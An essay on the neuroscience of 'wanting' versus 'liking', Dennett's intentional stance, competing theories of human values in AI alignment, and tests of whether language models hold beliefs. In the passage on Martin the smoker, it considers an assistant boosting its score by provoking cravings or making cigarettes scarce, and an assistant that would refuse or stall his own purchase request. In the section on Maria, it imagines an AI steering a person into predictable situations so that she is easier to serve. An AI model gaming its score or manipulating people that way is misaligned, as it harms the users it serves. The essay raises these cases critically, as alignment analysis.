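An animal can also want something it has learned to avoid. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled that a solution about three times as salty as seawater was about to run into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

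The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, although the salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as before. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever.

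On a standard account of reward learning, a cue's value comes from what has followed it in the past, so the rats should have kept away from the salt lever until they had tasted the salt again and liked it. Mike Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the brain recalculates a cue's pull each time the animal meets it. Ignoring later rewards, the pull is the learned value plus the natural logarithm of a factor, κ, that depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a learned value of −2 stays at −2. If κ rises to 55, its logarithm is about 4 and the pull becomes +2. This factor must be specific to salt, because a general increase should also have raised the pull of the sugar lever, unless that was already at its maximum.

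The experiment separates wanting from past experience but not from liking. Over 80% of the rats made pleasure faces at the salt lever, and they enjoyed the salt itself when it arrived later that day. This fits an objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. Toxins and addictive drugs are artificial, but so are casinos and phone notifications, and AI systems collect much of their data about people's preferences in surroundings like these.

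Researchers agree less about what dopamine does. Many think it carries a learning signal, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. In reply, Heck and colleagues cite differences between individual rats. When a lever signals that food is about to drop into a dish, some rats go to the lever and others to the dish. Both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but only the rats that go to the lever show a surge of dopamine when it appears. In support of the learning view, *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports that dopamine matters for learning about events that involve no reward. Dopamine may well contribute to both learning and wanting. That would make it a poor label for any one mental state, but wanting and liking would still be different.

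### Craving in people

Terry Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction in 1993 and reviewed the evidence for it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They hold that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drugs and their cues, sometimes for years. These people come to "want" the drugs more while liking them the same or less. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

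Some of the best evidence that people can want something more without liking it more comes from Parkinson's patients. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients crave dopamine medication itself and take far more than their doctors prescribe, though they don't like it more than other patients do.

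People can even "want" something without knowing that they do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An AI that learned their preferences from their statements would have reached a different conclusion from one that learned from their choices.

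The evidence on ordinary smokers is weaker. *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking* (File, Petro and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 123 current smokers imagined a cigarette, then said how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist it. More dependent smokers had a larger gap between wanting and liking, but the correlation was only 0.28. Smokers with a larger gap also noticed changes to smoking-related objects sooner, though this result appeared only after the researchers dropped two of their four test images. Needing willpower is at best an indirect sign of "wanting", since a cigarette may be hard to resist because smoking it would prevent withdrawal symptoms.

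Researchers are still dividing reward into more parts. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a July 2026 review, separates the conscious expectation of pleasure from both "wanting" and "liking", and treats memory for rewards as a mixture of several processes.

### One smoker and three assistants

Martin craves a cigarette after dinner, gets little pleasure from smoking it, and wishes he could quit. He is a fairly typical smoker. According to *Neural substrates of smoking and reward cue reactivity in smokers*, most smokers say they want to quit, and most attempts fail within ten days. Suppose Martin has an AI assistant that does his shopping, plans his route home and filters what he sees on his phone.

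An assistant that served his "wanting" would keep cigarettes in the house by dinner time. He would smoke one every evening, which would look like proof that the assistant had been right. If the assistant scored points for each craving it satisfied, it could score more by causing cravings, perhaps by showing him pictures of cigarettes. Making the supply unreliable might also raise its score, since rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that always does.

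An assistant that served his "liking" would track how much he enjoys each cigarette. It might find that he enjoys the first one of the day and barely notices the others. It would then buy fewer cigarettes and more ice cream because he would enjoy that more, not because of a rule against smoking.

An assistant that served the smoker's wish to quit would order nicotine patches and send him home by a street without a tobacco shop. But if he told it one evening to buy a pack, it would have to refuse or at least stall. Telling it to follow his instructions doesn't resolve this, because on Monday he told it not to let him buy cigarettes.

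Berridge and Aldridge use a scheme from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that distinguishes the value a person predicts, the value that drives his decision, the value he experiences and the value he remembers. "Wanting" belongs with the value that drives decisions. An assistant could go by any of these. If it went by remembered value, and Martin fondly remembers smoking on a beach ten years ago, it might book him a beach trip and pack cigarettes.

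None of this would surprise Martin, since people have long had separate words for craving, enjoying and wishing. A realist can fairly say that the experiments support folk psychology here more than they undermine it. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace the everyday vocabulary, but in this case it has mostly made it more precise. The experiments are a bigger problem for the idea that alignment researchers use most, which is that they can infer a single preference ranking from a person's choices. Martin's choices follow his craving, and a single ranking can't put the cigarette both above and below going without it.

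People can also crave an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking for some people, and colder for others. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. Those versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though four weeks of conversation did not detectably improve their wellbeing.

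Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. The evidence is suggestive, but sadness at parting is not the same as the wanting that Berridge measured in rats, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The finding about ratings is firmer and matters more for training. Developers usually collect judgments of short exchanges, and in this study first impressions overstated how engaging people would find a warm model after a month.

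### Schroeder's answer: desire is one of these systems

A realist can accept all these experiments and still hold that only one of the systems is desire. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder (2004) links desire to motivation, pleasure and reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory identifies desire with motivation. If Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and any pleasure is a side effect. Schroeder instead argues that to desire something is for the brain's learning system to treat it as a reward, so that getting it strengthens whatever led to it. On his theory, motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire, as fever is of flu.

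Whether the rats without dopamine still desired sugar depends on the theory of desire. They did if desire is pleasure, but not if it is motivation. For Schroeder, the answer depends on whether they could still learn from rewards. He places the reward signal in the dopamine system, which suggests that they had lost their desires, although they could still learn to dislike a drink. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, also ties desire to the reward learning system, but identifies it with a different state of that system, the expectation that something will be rewarding.

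A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions how Schroeder gets from learning to desire. Schroeder argues, roughly, that learning theory shows what a reward is, that a reward is something one desires, and that learning theory therefore shows what desire is. But "reward" may not mean the same thing both times. In learning theory, a reward is whatever produces a certain kind of learning, whereas an ordinary reward, such as a prize for finding a lost dog, is something a person earns or works for. Schroeder also assumes that everyday words can name natural kinds whose nature scientists have not yet discovered. This assumption resembles the more forgiving of the two theories of reference that Stich discussed, so anyone who prefers the stricter theory can reject the argument.

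Even if Schroeder is right, an assistant that served Martin's desires in proportion to their reward signals would probably buy the cigarettes, because nicotine acts powerfully on his reward system. A defender could answer that nicotine triggers the signal chemically, and so doesn't reveal a desire of matching strength. That may be correct, but it would only settle what the word "desire" refers to, and the engineer would still have to decide whether the assistant should serve desires in that sense.

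### Predictions in place of values

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, seems to do away with desire altogether. Friston and colleagues argued in 2012 that an agent doesn't need a separate reward or value function. It needs only predictions about the states it will be in, and it acts to make those predictions come true. On this account, Anna's brain predicts that she will be dry, and when she sees dark clouds, she takes an umbrella so that the prediction comes true.

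The change is smaller than it sounds, because anyone can convert a list of values into probabilities and back. Suppose Anna's brain gives a probability of 95% to being dry and 5% to being wet. The natural logarithm of 95 divided by 5 is about 2.9, so she will act much like an agent without such predictions that values being dry 2.9 points more than being wet. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same arithmetic to convert scores into a rater's likely picks.

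Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied in 2022 that active inference models of decision-making still contain desires. They grant that models of movement may not, because a person need not desire the position their arm is predicted to reach in half a second. But the models of decisions contain terms for what the agent desires and how strongly. They illustrate this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. They also argue that the theory refines folk psychology by separating the drive for information from the drive for reward.

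Their case is convincing, because an ordinary prediction changes with the evidence. If Anna gets soaked, she stops expecting to be dry. The prediction that moves her to act has to persist after she is soaked and make her look for shelter, which is what people expect a desire to do.

The distinction also matters for alignment. Martin confidently predicts that he will smoke tonight, and someone who has always been poor may predict that she will stay poor. An AI that helped people fulfil their predictions would have to tell these forecasts apart from predictions that people act to make true, and for that it would need the distinction between belief and desire that the theory seemed to have removed.

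### Defining human values by the brain or by evolution

Some alignment researchers want to define human values scientifically before trying to align an AI to them. One proposal places values mainly in the web of verbal concepts that people absorb from their culture, which is only loosely connected to innate drives. Another defines values as the evolved psychology behind moral intuitions that nearly everyone shares. *Pleasure and Desire* links evolution to pleasure as well, arguing that pleasure carries information about what is adaptive.

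Such definitions give researchers something to check people's statements against, which matters if cocaine users can't say which button they prefer. They also let researchers call a choice a mistake without asking the chooser, for example when "wanting" is high and "liking" is close to zero. The evolutionary definition explains why strangers agree about so much, but it doesn't address their differences.

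But a brain measurement is a risky target. Diazepam, a tranquilliser, roughly tripled the pleasure reactions of Berridge and Robinson's most depleted rats to the same sugar water. An AI that aimed to increase "liking" in people's brains could likewise do so with drugs, without changing anything else in their lives. Few people would call that acting on their values, and their objection would not rest on a mistake about neuroscience.

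Defining human values by their evolutionary origin has a similar problem, because hostility to outsiders and the urge to dominate evolved too, along with sympathy and fairness. Defenders reply that their definition can include the ability to reflect on inherited impulses and change them, since that ability also evolved. But then people use reflection to decide which impulses count, and the fact that all of them evolved doesn't help them choose.

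Two neuroscientists could likewise agree about every measurement of Martin's brain and still disagree about whether the assistant should buy the cigarettes. They could establish which of his states best predicts relapse, which changes from hour to hour, and which he can report accurately. To make a recommendation, they would need a further premise, such as that pleasure is what makes a life go well, or that people should make the final decisions about their own lives.

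Most people would probably side with Martin's wish to quit, but a general rule of deferring to considered wishes can go wrong. Someone with anorexia may wish, after much thought, to go on losing weight. An engineer who tries to serve every state at once still has to decide how much pleasure is worth how much frustrated craving, which she can't learn from a brain scan.

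## Dennett's intentional stance and values as patterns in behaviour

If the engineer can't learn from a brain scan which of Martin's states to serve, she could look at his behaviour instead. According to Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, that is the right place to look for anyone's beliefs and desires, whatever we find in the brain. This suits alignment researchers, since machine learning is good at finding patterns in behaviour. But a pattern can be real and still be too imprecise to determine what an AI should do.

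### Three ways to predict what something will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, roughly as a cook does when she expects a forgotten pan to burn. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance no longer works if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and predicting its behaviour then requires the physical stance.

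We use the intentional stance for things too complicated to predict from their physics or design. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit a person with the truths that matter to her and that she has had a chance to learn. For desires, we start from a standard list that includes survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and we need a special explanation for anything bizarre or self-destructive. We also start by assuming she is perfectly rational, and assume less rationality as we get to know her.

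Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably, and in quantity, from the intentional stance. He considers the objection that the lectern in his lecture room would then qualify, since it behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He answers that attributing these states to the lectern gives us no predictions we didn't already have. He does think, however, that thermostats differ from people only in degree. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so it is hard to say that its states are about heat. If we add an eye that recognises shivering people and let it shop around for fuel, it can no longer be reinterpreted as a water-level controller, because fewer interpretations fit a system that has more ways of dealing with the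 world.

On Dennett's view, we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success doesn't depend on our choice, and desires exist even for observers clever enough to predict behaviour from physics alone. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other finger movements, or another broker altogether, would have had the same effect on the market.

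### When a pattern is real

Ten years later, Dennett (1991) offered a more exact test in *Real Patterns*. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He illustrated this with six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The same program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on in each row, which produces five black bars. It also got some dots wrong at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the noisiest. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, so a picture contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer.

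To estimate the lengths, suppose that stating the rule for the bars and the share of wrong dots takes 50 bits. The receiver must also learn which dots are wrong. If the share is *p*, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits to identify them, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Wrong dots | Bits to identify them | Total, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 |
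| 10% | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 33% | 823 | 873 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

The bars are therefore a real pattern in every picture except the noisiest, where describing them takes more bits than sending the dots. The website Geometry Matters shows a similar test by Tyler Millhouse with 65 KB image files. The cleanest compressed to 1 KB, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB as the noise increased, and the noisiest did not compress.

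The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose Maria had 300 occasions to lie last year, and we have a list of them that notes when the truth would have hurt someone. Recording whether she lied each time takes 300 bits. Jones's rule is that Maria tells the truth. It takes 20 bits to state, and listing its 30 exceptions takes about 141 more, for a total of about 161. Brown's rule is that she tells the truth unless it would hurt someone. It takes 40 bits to state, but listing its nine exceptions takes only about 58 more, for a total of about 98.

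Both patterns are real. Brown's description is shorter, but he has to work out whose feelings are at stake every time he uses it. In Dennett's example, two characters with these names bet on dots, and the one with the cruder rule may get just as rich because he can place more bets. Which rule is better depends on how much effort we can spend and how dangerous mistakes are. So whether Maria values honesty alone, or honesty tempered by kindness, depends partly on how much error we are willing to accept. Jones's rule is good enough for an assistant that checks her tax return, but an assistant that drafts her letters to a grieving friend should use Brown's.

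### Why neuroscience need not abolish the pattern

Churchland expected a mature neuroscience to replace folk psychology. Dennett's reply starts from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. A single rule determines every cell's next state. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Certain five-cell patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a chess-playing computer from such patterns. Knowing only the rule, a person could predict the computer's behaviour perfectly by tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she recognised it as a chess player, she could instead guess its next move in her head, though she might be wrong.

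Dennett thinks neuroscience is in the same position. It could predict more than folk psychology does, but describing all of someone's neurons is close to sending the picture dot by dot. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict that he will duck without tracing the light from the brick to his eye. Churchland had called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" in 1979, so the two men agreed that it works. Dennett rejects the suggestion that people believe this only because they encourage one another to. He answers that people have got rich by selling astrology, but nobody has ever done so by betting on its predictions.

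Realists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubt that the pattern could exist unless something in the brain with the same structure produced it. Dennett compares the pattern to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing follows although nothing in the bird represents them. Selection favours animals that mostly believe what is true and want what is good for them, and they need not store their beliefs one by one. If that is right, Network A, which spreads its 16 propositions over the same weights, is not evidence against the existence of beliefs.

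This seems a good answer to the eliminativist, but it sets a low standard for calling a pattern real. In the picture with 33% noise, describing the pattern as bars saves only 27 bits out of 900, yet the bars still count as real. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which requires that a short program be able to translate the physical system into the pattern. That would rule out far-fetched interpretations, but two sensible ones could both pass.

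### Two interpretations of one person

In one of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but not all, so they sometimes make different predictions. Suppose each makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 940 and are right about 870 of these. On the other 60, one of them must be right, and each is right 30 times, so both are right 90% of the time overall. If neither can find anything in the disagreements he got wrong that would improve his account, Dennett says, there may be no deeper fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs.

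Donald Davidson, who held a similar view, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while the two scales never do. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can still attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Someone watching closely enough would have seen the signs in her last moments, but only in details that both men treat as noise.

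That is hard to accept, and it depends on counting a wrong guess about dinner the same as a wrong guess about a death. An engineer would give Brown's success far more weight and use his interpretation. Dennett could allow this, since he thinks people choose between patterns on practical grounds. But then the engineer needs a view about which errors matter most before she can settle what Ella wants, and she was hoping to learn what matters from Ella.

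Dennett also mentions two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Martin's friends could be in this position. They all expect him to resolve to quit on Monday and to be smoking by Thursday. One thinks that he wants to quit and that the cigarettes are lapses, while another thinks that he likes his life as it is and that the resolutions are the lapses. No further record of Mondays and Thursdays will settle this, so an assistant that hopes to correct Martin's mistakes can't learn from the record alone which acts were mistakes. (There is also a formal proof that behaviour by itself doesn't fix preferences.)

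In 1981 Dennett thought there was a negligible chance in practice that equally good interpretations of a person would differ radically, because people are so intricately connected to the world. He was probably right. But an AI that makes decisions for millions of people will often encounter small differences between equally good interpretations, sometimes when the decision is serious.

### The blue-minimizing robot

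A pattern may also hold only in the surroundings where people observed it. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, scans the scene, fires at any area where the camera registers enough blue, and moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

If the robot is in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of something blue, it fires at the hologram repeatedly, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If its camera is fitted with a colour-reversing lens, it shoots yellow things instead and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander thinks that revising the description of its goal to "minimise whatever looks blue to its present camera, except in the case of holograms" would be like overfitting a curve. In his view, the robot has no goal and just executes a program. If anyone ever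 had the goal of ridding the world of blue, it was the robot's makers. He then imagines that the robot gets human-level intelligence but can learn about itself only by watching what it does. It concludes that it is on a quest against blue, and is ashamed when it starts shooting yellow things.

Dennett can agree about the simple robot. The design-stance description "fires where the camera registers blue" is about as short as "wants to get rid of blue" and right in more cases, so there is little reason to mention wants. People are different. If someone swapped Anna's glasses for a colour-reversing pair, she would notice and take them off. A goal is a stronger pattern if someone pursues it by new means when the old ones fail than if it disappears with a change of lens. Researchers can test for this by changing the circumstances.

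Some human values would probably pass such a test and others would not. Parents who care about their children's health will switch medicines when they learn that the first doesn't work. But a man who has always seemed to value loyalty in a village where everyone knew everyone may only have had habits that suited the village. Neither he nor an AI with a complete record of his life there could tell whether he valued loyalty or only had those habits until he moved away.

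One of Alexander's readers objected that we do not need to extrapolate from people's behaviour, because we can ask them what they want. This is an advantage we have with people and lack with the robot. But a person's answer may itself be a theory she formed by watching her own behaviour, like the clever robot's belief in its quest.

### Turchin's argument that values are only descriptions

The AI safety writer Alexey Turchin and his co-author Denkenberger reviewed 22 authors in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* and found theories that contradict one another. Some locate values inside the brain, and others find them only in behaviour such as choice or approval. In 2019, Turchin went on to argue that human values are useful descriptions of people, not real objects, and that building a powerful AI around them would be risky.

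His argument is roughly as follows. An AI can learn someone's values only if there is a definite set of facts to learn. Real things don't depend on who is looking, but descriptions do, as when we count the same ridge as one mountain or three depending on how finely we look. If a programmer writes a goal into a machine, there is one right answer about what the goal is. A person's values, however, are not stored in any part of the brain as a list of rules. They are spread through the whole brain, like the learned behaviour of a trained neural network. So "values" is a label for regularities that we could have summarised differently, and summaries that match in ordinary life may differ in new cases, such as whether to copy human minds into computers. Predicting people correctly 80% of the time is good enough for selling T-shirts, but a powerful AI would make its most important decisions in exactly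 the cases where the summaries differ.

Turchin also argues that values are poor predictors even in ordinary life. He cites a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry stopped, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. According to the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, the correlation between a person's traits or past behaviour and what he does in a new situation is 0.3 at best.

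These findings are weaker evidence against treating values as patterns in behaviour than they seem. Anyone who took the intentional stance, and knew that a student was late and wanted to be on time, would expect him to help less. The experiment counts against predicting people's behaviour from one noble value in isolation. Also, a trait that predicts single acts badly can predict averages well. If any two acts correlate at 0.3, the average of 25 acts correlates at about 0.9 with the average of another 25. But averaging doesn't help predict a single momentous decision, which is the kind that worries Turchin.

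Dennett would reject the inference that values aren't real because they are descriptions. The number of mountains depends on how deep a dip we require between separate peaks, but once we choose a depth, the shape of the ridge determines the count. Similarly, people's behaviour determines whether a description of their values is shorter than a list of their acts. It is also unclear whether written code would give Turchin the definite fact he is looking for, since Alexander specified his robot's program completely and we could still argue about its goal.

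So Dennett is right about the word "real", but this hardly affects Turchin's practical conclusion, which requires only that equally good descriptions can disagree about new cases. Dennett's example of Ella supports that claim. A better defence is that these descriptions can still agree on some cases. On almost any account of human values, people don't want an AI to injure them or kill their families, and engineers could do a lot with that much agreement.

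Turchin has a separate worry that would remain even if the description were unique. Many human desires are safe only because something else limits them. A fox in a henhouse kills far more than it can eat because it never evolved a limit on killing, while people rely on feeling full to know when to stop eating. An AI that learned a desire but not its limit could do great harm even if its description of the desire were accurate. Dennett's test doesn't guard against this, because it measures how well a pattern fits the behaviour we have seen, not what happens when someone maximises it.

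### Values as characters in a fiction

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, take a position between Turchin's and Dennett's. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of a strange object, a "squirgle", that exists only in the video. Viewers can still recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that its shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that treating the images as showing one object makes them easier to predict. Harry Potter is a thing in the same way, and readers can be right or wrong about him even though he doesn't exist.

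Wentworth and Lorell think human values are patterns of this kind, which we see on a "screen" made up of the reward signals in our own brains. On their view, a person's values are real to the extent that her reward signals are easier to summarise as coming from one consistent valuation. This applies Dennett's test to different data, since Wentworth insists that values summarise rewards, not behaviour. Unlike mental fictionalism, the view doesn't require anyone to pretend. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the signals might not compress in this way, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

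The advantage of their proposal is that it allows for people being wrong about their own values. Someone who thinks he wants power may find that he is too squeamish to trample on others to get it. If he would always have been squeamish, he has learned something about his values, like a viewer who notices the scratch. If having a child changes what he finds rewarding for years afterwards, his values have changed, as if the screen now showed a different squirgle. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug the way viewers would treat half the screen turning blue, as a fault in the television.

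Deciding when a reward signal is faulty is harder than they suggest. As one commenter pointed out, some drug users say that the drug is wonderful and that they value it. Whether the signal is faulty or has revealed something the person values then seems to depend on which urges she already accepts as her own. The work on "wanting" and "liking" adds another difficulty, because Martin's craving and his pleasure don't always match. If both count as reward signals, he has two that conflict.

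Another commenter raised the example of rats that came to like salt when their bodies seemed to lack sodium, and preferred to say that the rats had valued a balanced body all along. Wentworth replied that the right account is whichever compresses the rewards better. His reply is consistent, but two accounts could compress the rewards equally well.

A third commenter imagined losing all reward signals and then getting a device for programming them back in. Such a person could seemingly use her values to decide which rewards to restore. If so, her values are not just a pattern in the rewards. Wentworth compared this to restoring a database from a backup, with the rewards still the normal source. But if she can rely on the backup when the source is gone, an AI trying to learn her values has reason to consult both.

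The comparison with fiction also raises a problem that Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss. Stories have gaps. J. K. Rowling never tells us how many times Harry sneezed in his first year at school, and there is no hidden fact about it. If values are like Harry, they may have gaps too. An AI that extended them to a completely new situation would then be adding to them, as a sequel adds to a story, and several different additions might fit the values people already have.

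Wentworth has since said that his account isn't quite right yet. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* (2025) urges people to name the particular preferences they mean. Wentworth replied in *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that he uses the phrase as a placeholder for something he can't yet define. He thinks the harder problem is how to point an AI at any target. That may be true, but the placeholder is useful only if the phrase turns out to refer to something.

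### Where an AI would have to stop

An AI could rely on such patterns for most everyday help. If Anna has carried an umbrella on every wet day for ten years, it makes no difference to her assistant whether a desire to stay dry is an inner state, a pattern or a fiction. A cautious designer might also have the assistant keep several interpretations of Anna that predict her equally well, and act on its own only where they agree. In the made-up figures for Ella, however, this would reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 7%, because Jones and Brown were both wrong on 70 of the 940 predictions they agreed on. Interpretations based on the same person's past are also likely to fail together when their circumstances change.

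To illustrate what happens when the pattern itself fails, Wentworth imagines a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order (*What Is the Alignment Problem?*, 2025). The goal makes sense because hens do form an order, with a few exceptions. If they pecked one another in circles, no hen could be third. The farmer could then reconsider why he wanted this, or try to make the hens form an order. The second option is alarming when applied to people. An AI that found Maria's values too untidy to serve could make her simpler, for instance by steering her towards situations in which she is easy to predict. Its score would improve, and its description of her would become more accurate on Dennett's test. Designers would have to forbid this separately, because nothing in the target rules it out.

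When interpretations disagree or the situation is new, an AI can ask people what they want. But Dennett points out that to put something into words, people often have to be more definite than they meant to be. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and has to tell the waiter how many. Once she has named a number, she has some reason to want exactly that number, though she had no such desire before. This doesn't matter with beans, but when a decision is permanent, the way an AI phrases the question could strongly influence what the person chooses. If an AI asks Maria whether she would like it to copy her mind into a computer, she may have no view until she has thought about it for a long time, and until then there is nothing on that question for the AI to be aligned with.

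## Tests of whether language models can be predicted by beliefs and values

An AI could match Maria's values by having similar values itself, or by having none and behaving as if it shared hers. The difference matters when it meets a situation its developers never tested. If it values honesty, they can expect it to be honest there too, whereas habits that only look like honesty may not extend beyond the situations it was trained on. So we have to ask whether the AI has values, as well as whether people do.

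Language models are also well suited to Dennett's test of belief, because researchers can question the same model hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers. Philosophers who write about AI often call the stance view interpretationism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 version requires that the beliefs and desires attributed to a rational system predict its actions "sufficiently well". They do not specify how accurate the predictions must be, but several experiments now measure their accuracy.

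### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder gave nine models decisions from three domains. Each decision depended on one unknown yes-or-no fact. The first domain concerned patients from a US health survey who might have chronic kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups had the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 questions about each case.

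Three of the questions asked how likely the fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose the standard, and the other 12 stated it in one of three ways. For example, a prompt might say to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not, or say that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. For anyone indifferent to risk, all three imply the same 20% cut-off.

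If a model has a belief about the patient, all 16 answers should reflect it. Smolin and Wilder represent that belief by a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, one for each case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log-odds(yes) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(*z*)

where the log-odds of something is the natural logarithm of its chance divided by the chance of its opposite. The numbers *a* and *b* belong to the question and stay the same for every patient. Together they fix a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model says yes half the time, and *b* fixes how sharply its answers change there. Suppose the threshold is 20% and *b* is 2. The model then screens a patient with a *z* of 0.3 about 75% of the time and one with a *z* of 0.1 about 16% of the time. If *b* is 8, these figures become 99% and less than 1%.

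The formula requires *b* to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes a "yes" answer more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, as a catalogue number can stand for a whole book, and a good fit would not be evidence of anything.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *a* and *b* from most of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then worked out *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

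### Strong models passed and weak ones did not

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general capability, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

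Critics have argued that language models lack beliefs because their answers change with the wording and their probabilities break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people are inconsistent in the same ways. They did find that weaker models often required a higher chance of disease to accept a bet than to choose screening on equivalent terms, which might reflect risk aversion. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

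A hospital's risk calculator might also pass much of this test, since it computes one number and compares it with a cut-off, though it couldn't play Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder also fitted their formula on two domains and two of the three wordings, then used it to predict answers in the remaining domain and wording. It still predicted the strongest models' answers well, which is the paper's best evidence that "belief" describes something general about those models.

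The result is less surprising than it looks, because every prompt told the model to reason before answering. A strong model could therefore write down a probability and compare it with the cut-off it was given. Dennett would presumably still count that as acting on a belief. The comparison between models is also slightly uneven, because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was unreadable. That removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra.

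It is also unclear whether these beliefs belong to the model or only to a particular conversation. In a further experiment, two models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a belief found in one conversation can be absent when the same model starts a new one.

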